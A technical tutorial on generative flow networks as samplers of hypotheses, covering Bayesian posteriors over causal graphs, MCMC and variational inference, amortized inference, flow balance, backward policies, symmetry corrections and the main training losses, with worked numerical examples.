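# Generative flow networks and amortized inference for sampling hypotheses

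## Why sampling hypotheses is hard

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a neural network that builds objects one piece at a time, such as molecules from fragments or graphs from arrows. After successful training, it produces each finished object with a probability proportional to a score that the user supplies. If the objects are hypotheses, and the score is a hypothesis's plausibility before the data came in multiplied by how well it accounts for the data, the network draws hypotheses in proportion to their credibility, as Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) explain in a tutorial. Statisticians wanted such a sampler long before anyone trained a neural network to be one, and their reasons for wanting it, like the difficulty of getting it, have little to do with neural networks.

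### One prediction from several theories

Suppose a laboratory measures two proteins, A and B, in four cells. In each cell, the proteins are either both active or both inactive. If a drug switches A on, how likely is it that B will then be active?

Three theories fit the observations to some degree: A drives B (A → B), B drives A (B → A), or there is no link and the agreement is a coincidence. Suppose each protein is active half the time, and an effect has the same state as its cause in 90% of cells. Under either linked theory, a particular agreeing outcome such as "both active" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Without a link, it has probability 0.25. The *likelihood* of a theory is the probability of the observed data if that theory is true, so it is 0.45⁴ for each linked theory and 0.25⁴ for the third. The *prior* is the probability given to a theory before seeing the data, and here the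 simplest theory, no link, has a prior of 0.5.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Chance that B is active after the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0.25 | 0.0410 | 0.01025 | 0.457 | 0.9 |
| B → A | 0.25 | 0.0410 | 0.01025 | 0.457 | 0.5 |
| No link | 0.50 | 0.0039 | 0.00195 | 0.087 | 0.5 |

In the GFlowNet literature, the product in the fourth column is the *reward* R(x) of the theory x. The sum of that column, about 0.0225, is the *partition function* Z, which statisticians call the evidence. Dividing each reward by Z gives the *posterior*, the probability of each theory given the data. The last column differs between the theories because forcing A to be on affects B only if the arrow runs from A to B.

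The *posterior predictive* averages the last column, with the posterior as weights: 0.457 × 0.9 + 0.457 × 0.5 + 0.087 × 0.5, or about 0.68. Picking the single most probable theory would instead give either 0.9 or 0.5, depending on how the tie between the top two was broken. The difference matters if an active B kills the cell. Deleu (2025), in *Generative Flow Networks*, a doctoral thesis on this kind of problem, warns that an arbitrary choice among equivalent causal models can lead to unsafe decisions.

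More data of the same kind would not settle which theory is right. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) point out in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that passive observation of two correlated variables cannot in general distinguish A → B from B → A, however many observations there are. A thousand more cells would rule out the "no link" theory but leave the other two with a probability of one half each, and a prediction of 0.7. Separating them would take an experiment that sets one of the proteins by force. Jain and colleagues distinguish this *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right theory and can be reduced by experiments, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise, such as the 10% of cells in the example where the effect fails to copy its cause.

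### Too many theories to add up

With three theories, Z takes a minute by hand. The trouble starts with more variables. A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles whose arrows run from causes to effects, and the number of such graphs on *n* labelled variables obeys a recurrence, starting from *a*₀ = 1:

$$a_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(-1)^{k+1}\binom{n}{k}\,2^{k(n-k)}\,a_{n-k}$$

The formula follows from the fact that every causal graph has at least one variable that no arrow enters. For each choice of *k* such variables, each one may or may not have an arrow to each of the remaining *n* − *k*, which gives the power of two. The remaining variables form a causal graph of their own. A graph with several such variables is counted more than once, and the alternating signs remove the repeats. For three variables the sum is 36 − 12 + 1 = 25.

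The number of possible graphs grows very quickly with the number of variables. *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives 543 graphs on four variables, 29,281 on five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. Even for ten variables, a small problem in biology, a computer that scored a billion graphs a second would need about 130 years to score them all. For eleven, it would need about a million years.

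Assuming that real effects have few direct causes rules out most of these graphs, but many remain. With at most three arrows into any variable, there are still about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ of the ten-variable graphs counted in OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) on n labeled nodes*. The same computer would finish scoring those in a year, but with two more variables it would again need a million years.

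The difficulty also arises in problems that don't involve graphs. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) describes a model that sorts *n* measurements into *K* groups. The calculation is easy for any one assignment of measurements to groups, but there are *K*ⁿ possible assignments, or about 7 × 10²³ for fifty measurements in three groups.

In all these cases anyone can quickly compute the reward of a single hypothesis, but the sum over all hypotheses, Z, is unknown. The posterior is then a *target distribution* known only up to a constant factor. Predictions can still be made without the full table, by averaging over samples. If we draw 100 theories from the posterior in the protein example and average their predictions, the answer will typically be within about 0.02 of 0.68. For predictions that are themselves probabilities, the number of draws needed for a given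 accuracy does not grow with the number of theories, so a hundred fair draws from 10¹⁸ graphs would work about as well as a hundred from three. The difficulty is getting fair draws without knowing Z.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

The older approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through the hypotheses by small random changes. At each step the algorithm proposes a change, such as adding or removing one arrow, and compares the rewards of the old and new hypotheses. In the classic version, where a change and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, it always accepts a change that raises the reward and accepts one that lowers it with probability R(new)/R(old). The algorithm doesn't need to compute Z, because Z cancels in the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. In the protein example, starting from A → B, it would accept a proposal to remove the arrow 19% of the time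 (0.00195/0.01025).

If such a chain runs for long enough, the share of time it spends at each hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's posterior probability. Blei and colleagues name this guarantee of exactness in the limit as the main attraction of MCMC, but it doesn't specify how long the chain must run. If the laboratory had seen twenty agreeing cells instead of four, A → B and B → A would each have a posterior probability of almost exactly one half. But a chain that can only add or remove arrows has to pass through "no link" to get from one to the other, and it would accept that step about once in 64,000 attempts. Anyone who stopped the chain after a few thousand steps would conclude that the direction of the arrow was certain.

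Each of the two graphs here is a *mode*, a region of high probability. In this toy case, adding a move that reverses an arrow would connect the modes directly. With many variables, two good graphs may differ in a dozen arrows, and every graph in between may fit badly. Jain and colleagues note that when modes are tiny and far apart, the time an MCMC chain needs to visit them all can grow exponentially.

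### Variational inference and the two divergences

*Variational inference* replaces the random walk with an optimization. One picks a family of manageable distributions *q*, and adjusts *q* until it lies as close as possible to the target *p*. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is not symmetric, so there are two of them. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, use the standard names:

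$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Both are zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. They differ in which mistakes they punish. Take the twenty-cell posterior again, with one half on each linked theory and about 0.000008 on "no link", and compare two poor approximations (with natural logarithms):

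| Approximation *q* | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on A → B | infinite | 0.69 |
| One third on each theory | 0.41 | 3.28 |

The forward divergence weights errors by *p*, so leaving out a theory that deserves half the probability is unforgivable, while wasting a third of the probability on a bad theory costs little. The reverse divergence weights errors by *q*, and the ranking flips. This is the small version of a general pattern that Zammit-Mangion and colleagues describe. When the family of *q* cannot match the target, minimizing the reverse divergence tends to give a distribution that is too narrow and sits on one mode, and minimizing the forward divergence gives one that is too wide and covers all of them. (Readers of the original papers should check the formula each time: Jain and colleagues correctly call the objective of variational inference a reverse divergence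 in one passage and a forward one in another.)

For averaging over theories, then, the forward divergence looks like the right one. Most variational inference nevertheless uses the reverse, for a practical reason. Written with rewards, the reverse divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\log q(x)-\log R(x)\big]+\log Z .$$

The unknown log Z does not depend on *q*, so we can ignore it and minimize the remaining expectation using only samples from *q* and their rewards. The negative of this expectation is called the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO) because it never exceeds log Z. Relying on samples from *q* creates a problem beyond the choice of divergence. If *q* never produces a sample from some mode, the estimate contains no information about that mode, and the optimization can converge without it even when the family includes distributions that cover it.

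Blei and colleagues write that variational inference tends to be faster than MCMC, but it finds only a distribution close to the target, generally underestimates the spread of the posterior, and has statistical properties that are less well understood. They would use MCMC on a small data set that took twenty years to collect, and variational inference on a billion text documents.

The forward divergence requires samples from *p*, which we don't have. We can draw from another distribution and reweight the samples, but *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) notes that reweighting can add variance, which grows as the two distributions move apart. If we can simulate data, there is a simpler way around the problem.

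### Amortized inference

In the four-cell example, we can train a neural network to predict the theory from the cells. We repeatedly draw a theory from the prior, simulate four cells from it, and score the network by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct theory. The network with the best average score outputs the exact posterior for every possible set of four cells. This training minimizes the forward divergence, averaged over data sets, without computing Z. Once the network is trained, finding the posterior for a new experiment takes one pass through it.

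*Amortized inference* means training a network once so that each later answer takes little computation. It is useful when the same kind of question recurs. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues mention a NASA satellite that takes about a million light spectra a day, each of which needs its own estimate of carbon dioxide. They also report that a trained network produced estimates with uncertainty ranges for over 2,000 regions of the sea surface in three minutes on one graphics processor.

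A GFlowNet amortizes in a somewhat different sense. It needs no simulated data sets, only a reward it can query, and it can be worth training even for a single data set. The compute-intensive search for good hypotheses happens during training. Afterwards, the network draws each sample through one short construction, independently of the last. Jain and colleagues argue that the network may also generalize. For example, if three modes seem to lie on a grid, a learner can guess where the fourth is, while an ordinary MCMC chain makes no use of the pattern. Their grid is only an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Bengio adds in a workshop talk, *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, that a network can also amortize the posterior predictive by outputting the average directly.

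Amortized inference gives fast answers, but their accuracy depends on how well the network was trained. The *amortization gap* is the accuracy lost by using one network for all inputs instead of fitting each input separately, and it widens when the network is too small or trained too little. *Posterior SBC* (2025), a paper on checking amortized methods, lists the lack of any guarantee when real data differ from the simulations as one of their two most pressing problems. Changing the model also often means training again. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, built a single network that accepts a description of the model along with the data, and found it competitive with slower methods while using much less computation per answer. Its output is always a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with one peak, so it cannot represent two separate explanations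 of equal weight.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and that would need a very capable sampler of theories. Its world model generates causal theories of the observed data, weighted by their posterior, with a prior that halves for every extra bit needed to write a theory down. An inference machine then answers questions with the posterior predictive. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the system should report the averaged probability of harm, as in the example of the drug and the two proteins. Nobody can list every theory of an interesting subject, so the world model has to sample them, and its samples would also serve as training data for the inference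 machine. Bengio and colleagues name GFlowNets among the methods for both parts and expect the approximation to improve with computing power, but they note that researchers have so far tried these methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to write out.

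## Defining the objects, the construction steps and the reward

Training a GFlowNet first requires deciding which objects it may produce, which steps build them, when building stops, and what reward each finished object receives. In the two-protein example, the objects were three causal graphs. Construction could start from the graph without arrows, with three options: add A → B, add B → A, or stop. The reward would be prior times likelihood, and the network would have to learn only this one choice.

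With more variables, the network makes several choices in a row, and different sequences of choices can end in the same graph. The order in which the arrows are added doesn't affect whether the causal theory is true, but a sampler that ignores how many orders lead to each graph will draw from the wrong distribution.

### States and flows

The *state graph* has a node for every partly built or finished object and an arrow for every construction step. When the objects are causal graphs, each node of the state graph stands for a whole causal graph. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) requires a single starting state *s*₀ from which construction can reach every other state, and it rules out cycles. Cycles cannot form if every step only adds pieces. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) extends the theory to state graphs with cycles.

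A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of steps from *s*₀ to a finished object. According to the tutorial by Bengio and colleagues, a trajectory ends when the network chooses a stop action or when the object meets a fixed condition, such as having exactly *n* elements. The same object can be finished in one trajectory and an intermediate stage in another. For example, the set {1} is a valid result if the network stops there, but the network can also continue from {1} to {1,2}.

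The word "flow" comes from a picture of water that enters at *s*₀, divides at every state and leaves through the finished objects. The flow F(s) is the amount passing through state *s*, and F(s→s′) is the amount taking one particular step. Two sets of probabilities follow:

$$P_F(s'\mid s)=\frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s)}\qquad\qquad P_B(s\mid s')=\frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s')}$$

The *forward policy* P_F gives the probability of each possible next step, and the trained network uses it to sample objects. The *backward policy* P_B gives the probability that the current state came from each of its predecessors. Sampling doesn't use P_B, but training needs it to divide an object's reward among the different ways of building the object.

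*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets. It proves that if the flow into every state equals the flow out, and the flow leaving at each finished object equals its reward, then the forward policy produces each object *x* with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the flow at *s*₀. Rewards must be positive because training uses logarithms of flows, but the list of allowed steps can exclude impossible objects. For causal graphs, this means never allowing an arrow that would close a cycle.

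### An example with three sets

Suppose the objects are the sets {1}, {2} and {1,2}, with rewards 1, 2 and 3, so Z = 6. Construction starts from the empty set ∅ and adds one element at a time. The network may stop at any set except the empty one. It can reach {1,2} by adding 1 first or 2 first.

A uniform backward policy treats the two orders alike: half of the flow into {1,2} comes from {1} and half from {2}. We can then compute the flows from the finished objects back to the start, because the flow through a state is its own reward plus whatever passes through it to later states:

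$$F(s)=R(s)+\sum_{s'}P_B(s\mid s')\,F(s')$$

Nothing comes after {1,2}, so its flow equals its reward, 3. For the other two sets, F({1}) = 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 and F({2}) = 2 + ½ × 3 = 3.5. These add up to 6, the flow at the empty set, which equals Z.

Dividing flows gives the forward policy. From the empty set, the network should add 1 with probability 2.5/6 = 5/12 and add 2 with probability 3.5/6 = 7/12. At {1} it should stop with probability 1/2.5 = 2/5 and otherwise add 2. At {2} it should stop with probability 2/3.5 = 4/7 and otherwise add 1. At {1,2} it can only stop. The sets then come out as follows:

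- {1}: 5/12 × 2/5 = 1/6
- {2}: 7/12 × 4/7 = 2/6
- {1,2}: 5/12 × 3/5 + 7/12 × 3/7 = 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/6

Real problems have far too many states for this calculation, so a neural network learns the forward policy, taking the current state as input. A training loss penalizes the network wherever the flows don't balance.

### Counting paths instead of objects

It is tempting to skip the backward policy and to aim for trajectories whose probability is proportional to the reward at their end. In the example, this gives {1,2} its full reward twice:

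| Trajectory | Flow | Correct probability | Reward at the end | Probability if proportional to that reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ → {1}, stop | 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/9 |
| ∅ → {2}, stop | 2 | 2/6 | 2 | 2/9 |
| ∅ → {1} → {1,2}, stop | 1.5 | 1/4 | 3 | 3/9 |
| ∅ → {2} → {1,2}, stop | 1.5 | 1/4 | 3 | 3/9 |

The set {1,2} now has probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues show that, in general, such a method samples *x* with probability proportional to *n*(x)R(x), where *n*(x) is the number of trajectories that lead to *x*. They designed the GFlowNet to remove this error.

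The error grows quickly with the size of the object. The arrows of a ten-arrow causal graph can be added in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, while there is only one way to build the graph with no arrows. The mistaken sampler would therefore multiply the odds of the ten-arrow graph against the empty one by about 3.6 million. Under a prior that halves for every extra bit of description, this would cancel about a 22-bit preference for the simpler graph.

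Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, an established method that trains a policy to collect high rewards while keeping its choices as random as possible, has this flaw. According to *GFlowNet Foundations*, it samples correctly only if the state graph is a tree, with a single path to each object, as when text is built one letter at a time from left to right. Deleu fixes this by correcting the reward for the multiple paths, and derives equivalences between maximum entropy reinforcement learning and GFlowNet training.

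### Fixed or learned backward policy

We chose to split the flow into {1,2} evenly, but the rewards allow other splits. If the backward policy always went from {1,2} back to {1}, the flows would be F({1}) = 1 + 3 = 4 and F({2}) = 2. The network would start with 1 two times out of three and then stop there a quarter of the time. It would start with 2 otherwise, and always stop after reaching {2}. It would still sample {1}, {2} and {1,2} with probabilities 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

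*GFlowNet Foundations* proves in general that the rewards and the backward policy together determine the flow, and that any backward policy leads to the right distribution if training succeeds. The choice of backward policy therefore affects only how easily the network learns. A uniform backward policy needs no training and gives the forward policy a fixed target. According to a short review of the options in *SynFlowNet* (2024), *Trajectory balance* (2022), whose loss the next section explains, trains the two policies together. This lets the flow shift towards construction orders that are easier to learn, but the forward policy's target changes during training. The older flow matching loss requires no choice of backward policy, because the network learns the flows of the individual steps and both policies follow from them, as *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) explains.

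Other proposals train the backward policy with its own objective. One spreads the flow over trajectories as evenly as possible, to help exploration. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024) notes that this is the same as the uniform policy when equally many paths lead to each predecessor of a state, as in the three-set example. *Pessimistic Backward Policy for GFlowNets* (2024) instead concentrates the flow on trajectories already seen in training, so that little goes to intermediate states the sampler has never visited. The trajectory-likelihood paper reports smaller gains from its method in more structured environments where exploration is easier, so a uniform policy seems a reasonable default there.

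Backward steps must also be valid. *SynFlowNet* builds molecules through chemical reactions, and undoing a reaction can lead to a compound that the forward steps could never have produced. It therefore trains the backward policy to stay on routes that begin at the initial state.

### The size of the steps and the reward exponent

Larger building blocks shorten the trajectories but increase the number of options at each step. When Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues assembled molecules from fragments, there were between 100 and 2,000 options per step. Large blocks also limit what the sampler can produce, since a molecule that the fragments cannot form has probability zero however long training lasts.

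When trajectories are long, the network gets little information about which early steps were good, because the reward arrives only at the end. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) describes this as a frequent obstacle for GFlowNets.

Raising the reward to a power β makes it more or less selective. With β = 4, the three sets have rewards 1, 16 and 81, and probabilities of about 0.01, 0.16 and 0.83. This can help chemists who want the best few candidates, and in the 2021 molecule experiment β = 4 shifted the samples towards higher rewards.

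When the objects are hypotheses, raising the reward to any exponent other than 1 changes the probabilities with which they are sampled. Squaring the rewards in the protein example would cut the probability of "no link" from 8.7% to 1.8%, even though the laboratory had collected no new data. Averaging predictions over such samples no longer gives the posterior predictive.

A high exponent should also make training harder. When β = 4, an object with ten times the reward of its neighbours has 10,000 times their reward, and a sampler gets no signal from that reward until it finds the object. How much harder training becomes depends on the problem. On a grid of 4,096 cells, Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues lowered the reward between the modes from 0.1 to 0.001, and their network was only slightly slower to find the modes. But random exploration can cover a grid of that size, whereas their molecule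 problem had up to 10¹⁶ states, which is too many to cover that way.

### Symmetric graphs

The path-counting error recurs, less visibly, in graphs with unlabeled nodes. For example, a program has three different actions for attaching a fourth atom to a triangle of three identical atoms, one for each atom of the triangle, but all three give the same graph. The only reverse action is removing the fourth atom. Ma, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* that treating the three actions as separate steps makes the flow three times too large.

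Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, worked out what this does to the finished objects. Let |Aut(G)| be the number of ways to relabel the nodes of a graph G that leave it unchanged. For graphs built node by node, the uncorrected sampler draws G with probability proportional to R(G)/|Aut(G)|, so symmetric graphs come out too rarely. The remedy is to multiply the reward by |Aut(G)| once, at the end of each trajectory. For molecules built from fragments C₁, …, C_k, the corrected reward is

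$$\tilde R(G)=\frac{|\mathrm{Aut}(G)|\,R(G)}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}|\mathrm{Aut}(C_i)|}$$

Without the denominator, the sampler would use symmetric fragments too often, because they offer many equivalent places to attach the next piece.

Kim and colleagues tested this on the 112 connected graphs with six unnamed nodes, giving each a reward of 1. The network estimated Z at 112 with the correction and at 26,706 without it. The second estimate is close to 26,704, the number of connected graphs on six *named* nodes, because the uncorrected sampler in effect counted every labelling as a separate object. Six nodes joined in a row can be labelled in 360 ways, but the graph with all possible edges in only one, so the uncorrected sampler would produce the row 360 times as often despite their equal rewards.

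This matters for real molecules, since more than half of those in ZINC250k, a standard collection, have at least one nontrivial symmetry. Among 5,000 molecules that Kim and colleagues built from fragments, the uncorrected sampler used the ring cyclohexane 5,220 times and the corrected one 1,042 times. The correction had a much smaller effect on the best molecules found, raising their average reward from 0.941 to 0.952, and hardly changed it when the network built molecules atom by atom. Someone looking for a few good molecules might not notice the error, but it will mislead anyone who treats sample frequencies as probabilities. Causal graphs over named variables don't have this problem, because exchanging two variables gives a different theory.

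Neural networks can also make the opposite mistake and treat different actions as the same. da Silva and colleagues describe a partly built graph with two possible next edges that lead to different finished graphs, but that common graph networks cannot distinguish. Such a network gives both finished graphs the same probability, whatever their rewards. In their example, giving the network information about the order in which earlier edges were added solved the problem. The theory guarantees that a forward policy based only on the current state can fit any reward, but a given network may be unable to represent that policy.

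### Continuous objects and random environments

Many hypotheses contain numbers, such as the strength of a causal effect, as well as structure. *A theory of continuous generative flow networks* (2023) replaces the state graph with a more general *measurable pointed graph*, and sums over states with integrals. The flow at the start is still the total reward, which is now an integral and must be finite. *MetaGFN* (2024) notes that the same losses still apply, with probability densities in place of the probabilities of single steps.

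For objects with both discrete and continuous parts, *GFlowNet Foundations* splits each step in two. The network first makes the discrete choice (which arrow to add), then draws the number (how strong the effect is). This is harder because the network must output a density that it can both evaluate and sample from. A Gaussian is convenient but may be too simple for the flows to balance, so the paper suggests alternatives such as mixtures of Gaussians.

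So far, each action has led to one known next state. That is natural when a computer assembles a hypothesis, but a laboratory that tries to make a particular protein may get a variant of it instead. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Generative Flow Networks*, give a small example in which ordinary training, run to completion, produces two outcomes with probabilities 0.42 and 0.58 when the rewards call for 0.33 and 0.67. Their solution separates the network's choice of an action *a* from the environment's response:

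$$F(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)=F(s')\,\pi_B\big((s,a)\mid s'\big)$$

Here π(a|s) is the policy, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′, and π_B is a backward policy over pairs of states and actions. The environment's probabilities are usually unknown, so a second network estimates them from recorded steps, and its errors carry over to the sampler. Pan and colleagues tested their method in grid worlds where random moves replaced a quarter of the chosen ones. On the larger maps, it found modes that samplers trained with the ordinary losses missed.

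Some target distributions cannot be achieved even when the environment's probabilities are known exactly. For example, if every available action leads to a particular outcome at least half the time, no policy can produce that outcome only a fifth of the time.

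## Choosing a training loss

For the three sets, we computed every flow by hand, working backwards from the rewards. A neural network starts with wrong flows and has to correct them from the few trajectories it is trained on, so it needs a measure of how wrong they are. The standard GFlowNet losses take two quantities that would be equal if the flows balanced, and square the logarithm of their ratio. They use a ratio because, with plain differences, the huge flows near the start would outweigh the small ones near the end. The losses differ in how much of a trajectory they compare at once. Comparing more at once makes learning faster but noisier.

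### Flow matching and detailed balance

*Flow matching*, the loss that Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares the flow into a state with the flow out of it. The network learns a flow for every step, and the loss at a state *s*′ is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{FM}}(s')=\left(\log\frac{\sum_{s}F(s\to s')}{\sum_{s''}F(s'\to s'')}\right)^2$$

A similar term pushes the flow of each stop action towards the reward. Suppose the network has the correct flows out of {1}, which are 1 for stopping and 1.5 for adding element 2, but estimates the flow into {1} at 2 instead of 2.5. The loss at {1} is then (log(2/2.5))², or about 0.050.

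The sum in the numerator takes a lot of computation because it runs over all predecessors of the state, and the network has to process each one to find its outgoing flow. A causal graph with ten arrows has ten predecessors, one for each arrow that could have been added last.

*Detailed balance*, from *GFlowNet Foundations*, avoids this sum by checking one step at a time:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DB}}(s,s')=\left(\log\frac{F(s)\,P_F(s'\mid s)}{F(s')\,P_B(s\mid s')}\right)^2$$

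The network now learns a flow for each state, the forward policy and, unless we fix it in advance, the backward policy. At the stop step, R(x) replaces F(s′). For the step from {1} to {1,2}, the correct numerator is 2.5 × 3/5 and the correct denominator is 3 × 1/2, both equal to 1.5. If all the steps into a state balance, adding them gives the flow matching condition, so zero loss everywhere again means correct sampling.

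With either loss, information about a reward moves slowly back along the trajectory. Suppose the network builds an object in 20 steps and the object has an unexpectedly high reward. The update raises the flow estimate for the last state, which no longer matches the estimate for the state before it. The network can correct that earlier estimate only when it visits the state again, and the mismatch then moves back one more step. If every state had its own entry in a table, the first decision would stay unchanged for about 20 rounds. *Trajectory balance* (2022) aims to fix this weakness, though it notes that using a neural network reduces the problem. States share parameters, so a correction to one changes the others, and trajectories visit early states far more often than late ones.

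### Trajectory balance

Their loss follows from multiplying the detailed balance conditions for all the steps of a trajectory. Every intermediate flow appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves Z at the start and the reward at the end. For a trajectory τ from *s*₀ to *s*ₙ = *x*, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{TB}}(\tau)=\left(\log\frac{Z\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})}{R(x)\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

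The network learns the forward policy, optionally the backward policy, and a single number, log Z. One update adjusts every decision in the trajectory.

Suppose both policies are right in the three-set example, but the estimate of Z is 5 instead of 6. For the trajectory ∅ → {1} → {1,2}, the numerator is 5 × 5/12 × 3/5 = 1.25 and the denominator is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. Their ratio is 5/6, so the loss is (log(5/6))², or about 0.033. The other three trajectories have the same ratio, and raising the estimate to 6 reduces all four losses to zero.

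Zero loss on every trajectory implies correct sampling. To see why, take one object *x* and add up the balance condition over all trajectories that end in it:

$$Z\sum_{\tau\to x}P_F(\tau)=R(x)\sum_{\tau\to x}P_B(\tau\mid x)$$

The sum on the left is the probability that the network produces *x*. The sum on the right is 1, because the backward probabilities cover every way of taking *x* apart. So the network produces *x* with probability R(x)/Z. These probabilities add up to 1 over all *x*, so the learned Z must equal the sum of all rewards. For {1,2}, the equation is 6 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 3 × (1/2 + 1/2).

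The proof requires zero loss on *every* trajectory, including those the network never samples. For example, a network could always begin by adding 1, then stop with probability 2/5, and estimate Z as 2.5. With the uniform backward policy, its loss would be zero on both trajectories it produces, even though it never produces {2}. A real network gives every step some probability, but that probability can be so small that training on the network's own samples never reveals the error. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the sampler is correct, and exploration beyond the current policy matters as much as the loss.

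### Learning Z or estimating it from a batch

Trajectory balance updates are noisy while the estimate of Z is wrong. Whitammer and colleagues therefore gave log Z a higher learning rate than the policies, 0.1 versus 0.001 on their grid problems. In large problems, the estimate may also start far from the true value. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) uses a physics benchmark where log Z is about 310. An optimizer that moved log Z by 0.1 per update would need about 3,100 updates to reach that value from zero.

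The alternative is to compute log Z afresh from each batch. For a batch of *B* trajectories, the value that minimizes the average trajectory balance loss is a simple mean:

$$\log\hat Z=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[\log R(x_i)+\log P_B(\tau_i\mid x_i)-\log P_F(\tau_i)\big]$$

Substituting this value into the loss gives the variance of the bracketed term across the batch. If the sampler is right, that term equals log Z for every trajectory, so the variance is zero. This variant is called VarGrad, after a variational inference method that Richter and colleagues published in 2020.

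If a network decides every choice in the three-set example by a fair coin, its four trajectories each have probability 1/4, and their ratios R·P_B/P_F are 4, 8, 6 and 6. A batch with one of each gives an estimated Z of 5.83 and a loss of 0.061. The network should go through {2} more often and {1} less often, and the gradient pushes it in that direction without a learned Z. However, the estimate is noisy when the batch is small, and it leaves out any mode the batch misses.

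### Subtrajectory balance

Trajectory balance gives noisy updates even when Z is correct. If two trajectories share their first five steps and then diverge, each one's update to those steps depends on everything that happens later, so the same early decisions can receive opposite corrections.

Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, apply the balance condition to every piece of a trajectory. For the piece from *s*ᵢ to *s*ⱼ, the loss is

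$$\mathcal L_{i:j}=\left(\log\frac{F(s_i)\prod_{t=i}^{j-1}P_F(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)}{F(s_j)\prod_{t=i}^{j-1}P_B(s_t\mid s_{t+1})}\right)^2$$

with R(x) in place of F(sⱼ) if the piece ends in a finished object. *Subtrajectory balance* is the average over all pieces, where a piece of length *j* − *i* has weight λ raised to the power *j* − *i*. As λ approaches zero, only single steps count and the loss becomes detailed balance. As λ grows without limit, only the complete trajectory counts and it becomes trajectory balance. A 20-step trajectory has 210 pieces, but the network processes each state only once, so the additional cost is small.

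The learned flow at an intermediate state replaces the part of a particular trajectory that comes after it. This reduces noise but introduces bias whenever the learned flow is wrong. Madan and colleagues measured both effects on an 8 × 8 grid, using a table instead of a neural network. They compared the update direction from 64 trajectories with the direction from 1,024. The two agreed most for detailed balance, less for subtrajectory balance, and least for trajectory balance. In the middle of training, a small batch with subtrajectory balance even gave a better estimate of the large-batch *trajectory balance* direction than a small batch with trajectory balance did, which means the reduction in noise outweighed the bias at that stage.

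| Loss | What the network learns | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | Flow of each step | Flows in and out of one state | Must process every predecessor; slow over long trajectories |
| Detailed balance | Flow of each state, policies | One step | Slow over long trajectories |
| Trajectory balance | Z, policies | A complete trajectory | Noisy updates |
| Subtrajectory balance | Flow of each state, policies | Pieces of every length | Biased if the learned flows are wrong; λ needs tuning |

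### What the early experiments found

The most common test is the *hypergrid*, which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced. The objects are the cells of a grid with *D* dimensions and *H* cells per side. Construction starts in one corner, and each step either increases one coordinate by 1 or ends construction. A plateau with a reward of about 0.5 lies near each of the 2ᴰ corners, and each plateau contains a peak of about 2.5. Everywhere else the reward is a small constant R₀. Lowering R₀ makes a sampler less likely to cross from one plateau to the next. On grids of moderate size, the exact target distribution is easy to compute, so researchers can measure the sampler's error directly.

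Whitammer and colleagues trained generative flow networks on an 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 grid and a 64 × 64 grid, which both have 4,096 cells, with R₀ between 0.1 and 0.001. All three losses available at the time reached the same low error within a million trajectories. Detailed balance and trajectory balance usually reached it sooner than flow matching, and trajectory balance was slightly faster than detailed balance on the four-dimensional grid. On the 64 × 64 grid, learning the backward policy instead of fixing it sped up training considerably. The network tended to take all its steps in one direction before turning, perhaps because that policy is simpler to represent.

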